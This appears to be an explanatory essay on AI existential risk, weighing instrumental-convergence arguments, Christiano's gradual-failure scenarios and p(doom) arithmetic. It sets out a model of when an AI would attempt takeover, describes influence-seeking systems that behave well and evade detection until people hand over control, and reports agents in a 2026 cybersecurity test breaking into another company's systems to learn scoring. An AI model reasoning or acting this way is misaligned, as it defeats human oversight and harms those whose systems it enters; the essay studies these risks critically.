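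The objection weakens claims about speed more. A machine that doubles in height, width and depth has eight times the volume, so how fast it is growing depends on the measure chosen. The same is true of intelligence. AI has also passed people in different abilities at very different times, with chess nearly twenty years before Go, and a lead in one area does not show how soon a lead in another will follow. This weakens the idea that AI will cross the whole human range in a single jump. AGI Friday largely gives up that idea, saying that how smoothly AI overtakes people matters less than that it eventually does, though a smoother path might give people more chances to shut it down.

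A commenter on the post expects even very capable AI to keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and are bad for the AI itself. It would learn to work around many of its weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a very large project would probably still include something it was bad at. The commenter does not think this removes the existential risk, but expects events to look stranger than in stories where the AI smoothly solves every problem. Such a weakness would protect people only if it affected something the AI needed to do and could not delegate to another system or a hired human.

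## Whether AI would seek power, and how likely a catastrophe is

An AI that could take over the world would be dangerous only if it tried to. The main argument that it would try is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history and philosophy of progress, sums this up by adapting a line from the astronomer Carl Sagan: to make an apple pie, "you must first become dictator of the universe". The blog's examples are extreme, including an AI that sends out self-copying probes to collect every resource within reach, but most come from the papers that introduced the idea.

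### From useful power to a takeover

The argument needs five premises to reach the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity.

1. The AI has goals about the world and pursues them over a long period.
2. More power would make it more likely to achieve nearly any such goal.
3. The AI recognises this and acts on it.
4. Gaining power is worth the cost and the risk.
5. The amount of power it seeks is enough to leave people with no control.

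Short versions of the argument tend to leave out the last two. Elton is not known to have objected to any of the five, but several philosophers have.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Even if power is useful to most agents, it doesn't follow that most would try to get enough of it to rule everyone else. Money and influence help with almost anything a person might want, for example, yet very few people try to overthrow a government.

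AI Impacts makes a similar point with the goal of finding romance. Taking over the universe would probably help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that it isn't worth considering for that purpose. The reply is that a takeover might be far easier for an AI than for a person. AI Impacts accepts that it would probably be easier, but asks by how much.

In a simple model, whether an AI has reason to attempt a takeover depends on q, its chance of achieving its goal by cooperating with people, and s, the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a successful takeover guarantees the goal and people switch the AI off after a failed one, the attempt makes sense only if s is greater than q. When people are happy to help and q is 95 percent, the AI would need to be more than 95 percent sure of winning. But even a 5 percent chance of winning is enough if people would almost certainly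 block the goal and q is 2 percent. Open-ended goals are more dangerous than this suggests, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could always gain something by taking more resources.

The calculation also shows why takeoff speed matters. In a fast takeoff, s could rise from near 0 to near 1 before anyone had checked the AI's goals.

### What follows if goals are random

Defenders of instrumental convergence often say that it holds for most possible goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this using decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, by asking what an agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. Gallow finds that such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later.

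To illustrate the preference for options, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome and the other to a room where it can pick any of nine. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will choose the room 90 percent of the time. Letting someone switch the agent off is like choosing the single outcome, because it can't choose anything afterwards.

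This gives Bostrom some support, but Gallow finds no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list and concludes that the case for catastrophe gets weak support at best. The 90 percent figure also depends on how one counts outcomes. And developers try to train in particular goals rather than picking them at random, although MIRI would reply that they cannot do so reliably.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Owning a billion dollars might then promote the goal of making a cup of tea, by raising the chance from 99.9 to 99.91 percent, but so small an increase is hardly a reason to pursue a billion dollars. Sharadin also considers an account based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues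 that neither account supports the alarming conclusion.

People who work with language models often dispute the first premise instead. The models they see do not pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency, and training seems to give them something more like a mixture of habits and personalities. This makes the simplest version of the argument less convincing. But even if an AI had many competing aims, money, computing power and freedom from interference could still help with most of them.

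These objections count against the claim that an intelligent AI with almost any goal would take over. They don't show that the AI that people build will be safe, because that depends on what goals it learns in training and how much power people give it.

### The failure Elton finds plausible

Elton likes the general thrust of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) and has wondered whether anyone has written a more concrete story of how such a failure might happen. Christiano doubts that a catastrophe would start with one powerful AI surprising its makers. He describes two ways people could lose control more gradually.

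The first scenario doesn't require any AI to seek power. Society gets better at achieving whatever it can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. A company can test which messages persuade people to buy something, but it is much harder to test which messages help them decide what is good for them. Police can reduce reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. AI would make all such efforts more effective. For a while, the results might look excellent, because the measures would mostly track what people wanted. Later, companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and advisers would tell investors that their money was doing good when it wasn't. People might notice that something was wrong, but they would rely on the same systems to understand and fix it.

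Elton has complained about a small human example of the same problem, though he did not link it to Christiano. Researchers have invented many complicated ways to show which parts of an image a neural network relies on. Elton thought that a very simple method, covering part of the image and seeing how the output changes, worked well, and he had seen no good argument that the complicated methods were better. He suspected that their inventors were trying to publish papers and impress reviewers instead of making something useful, which is harder to measure than the number of publications.

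Christiano's second story does involve power. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well, because people would then use and trust it. Training could therefore favour it as strongly as a system that only wanted to do its job. Christiano argues that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while far fewer would match what its developers intended. He says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers.

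People would catch and correct some of these systems, but this could leave the ones that were best at avoiding detection. Meanwhile, the economy and the armed forces would come to depend on AI. Christiano expects the final loss of control to come at a moment of weakness, such as a war or a major cyberattack. A few automated systems would behave badly in the unfamiliar conditions, their failures would disrupt others, and people would no longer be able to recover.

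This second story still involves a form of power-seeking but doesn't require a sudden takeoff, so doubts about fast takeoff don't rebut it. In terms of the earlier calculation, s can rise slowly because people hand over control, and an influence-seeking AI has good reason to cooperate until s is high enough. Christiano's argument also uses a modest version of instrumental convergence, so anyone who accepts the second story accepts part of that thesis. Elton did not say whether he had one story or both in mind.

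A slow loss of control gives people more time to find out what their systems are doing. Elton has pointed to an experiment in which people predicted an image-recognition network's behaviour better from real images than from the artificial ones that Chris Olah's method produces. He added that the comparison was not quite fair, because Olah was trying to understand the network's mechanism in detail. That kind of understanding would matter for catching an influence-seeker, because the system would ordinarily behave well and people would need to know what it would do in a situation they had never tested.

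In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This supports the claim that capable agents will seek access nobody gave them if it helps with a task. It is weak evidence for convergence, because convergence is about agents with very different goals and these agents were all taking the same kind of test. Their apparent motive also doesn't show that they wanted lasting power or cared about their own survival. That motive fits Christiano's first story at least as well as his second.

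### The arithmetic of p(doom)

Elton has no known p(doom) and has published no known argument against high estimates. Whether his doubts about takeoff imply a low figure depends on how the steps of the argument combine. The percentages in this table are made up to show the effect.

| How catastrophe could happen | Chance of each step or route | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
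| All five steps must happen | 80% | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| All five steps must happen | 50% | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| Any of three independent routes is enough | 10% | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |

Someone can think every step of an argument is likely and its conclusion is probably false, because all the steps have to hold. Several routes to disaster that each seem unlikely can also add up to a total risk of more than one in four.

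Suppose a person assigns an 80 percent probability to each of the five steps of the classic argument, and Elton's objections persuade them to lower the probability of rapid self-improvement to 20 percent. Their estimate of the probability of catastrophe falls from 33 to 8 percent. But this calculation assumes that catastrophe requires a fast takeoff. If a slow takeoff would lead to catastrophe half as often as a fast one, the estimate would be 25 percent instead of 8. How much Elton's objection lowers the estimate therefore depends mostly on how dangerous a slow takeoff would be, and he finds a slow takeoff more plausible than a fast one.

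Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy when people mistakenly arrive at a tiny probability by multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky says people forget to ask how likely each stage is given that the earlier ones have happened, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100 percent, and overlook other routes to the same result.

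Dependence can change the estimate greatly. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 3 percent. The correct answer is about 30 percent, because the steps tend to happen or fail together. For separate routes, assuming independence overstates the risk instead. If the three routes in the table all had the same cause and always occurred together, the total risk would be 10 percent instead of 27.

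Even with this reply, a long argument can be unlikely. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance after taking the earlier steps into account should still accept the 3 percent.

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gives a real example of this. Robins posted it on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to a follow-up about a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins first gave probabilities to eleven claims, including that people can solve the problem of aligning superintelligence and that an unaligned superintelligence would spare people. This produced a p(doom) of about 37.5 percent. Robins found that far too high and lowered it to 3.38 percent to adjust for possible biases and for factors the list had missed. (The follow-up does not use the 2.76 percent in the original title.) The estimate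 later rose to 17.42 percent, partly because Robins changed some of the eleven probabilities.

The method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal places. If each of the eleven claims is a separate way to avoid catastrophe, a result of 37.5 percent means that each has, on average, about a 91 percent chance of being false. Lowering that to 80 percent would reduce the result to 9 percent. The adjustments had an even larger effect. They divided the estimate by eleven, based on Robins's judgement that the first answer was too high.

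People also disagree about what a probability of doom measures. The essay *varieties of doom* describes doom as a range of possible outcomes, not a single event, and rejects the convention that anyone whose estimate is above 10 percent is a "doomer" for whom the right response to AI is already obvious. In Christiano's first story, people might survive and even live comfortably while permanently losing the ability to steer their society. That is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but someone who takes "doom" to mean extinction would not count it and would give a lower probability.

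Those who still ask for a probability reply that large differences between estimates matter even if small ones don't. Two people who say 30 and 70 percent will probably agree that the danger is urgent, so settling which of them is right matters little. Someone who says 0.1 percent disagrees with both about what to do, and it is reasonable to look for the reason by asking which step in the argument or route to catastrophe explains the gap.
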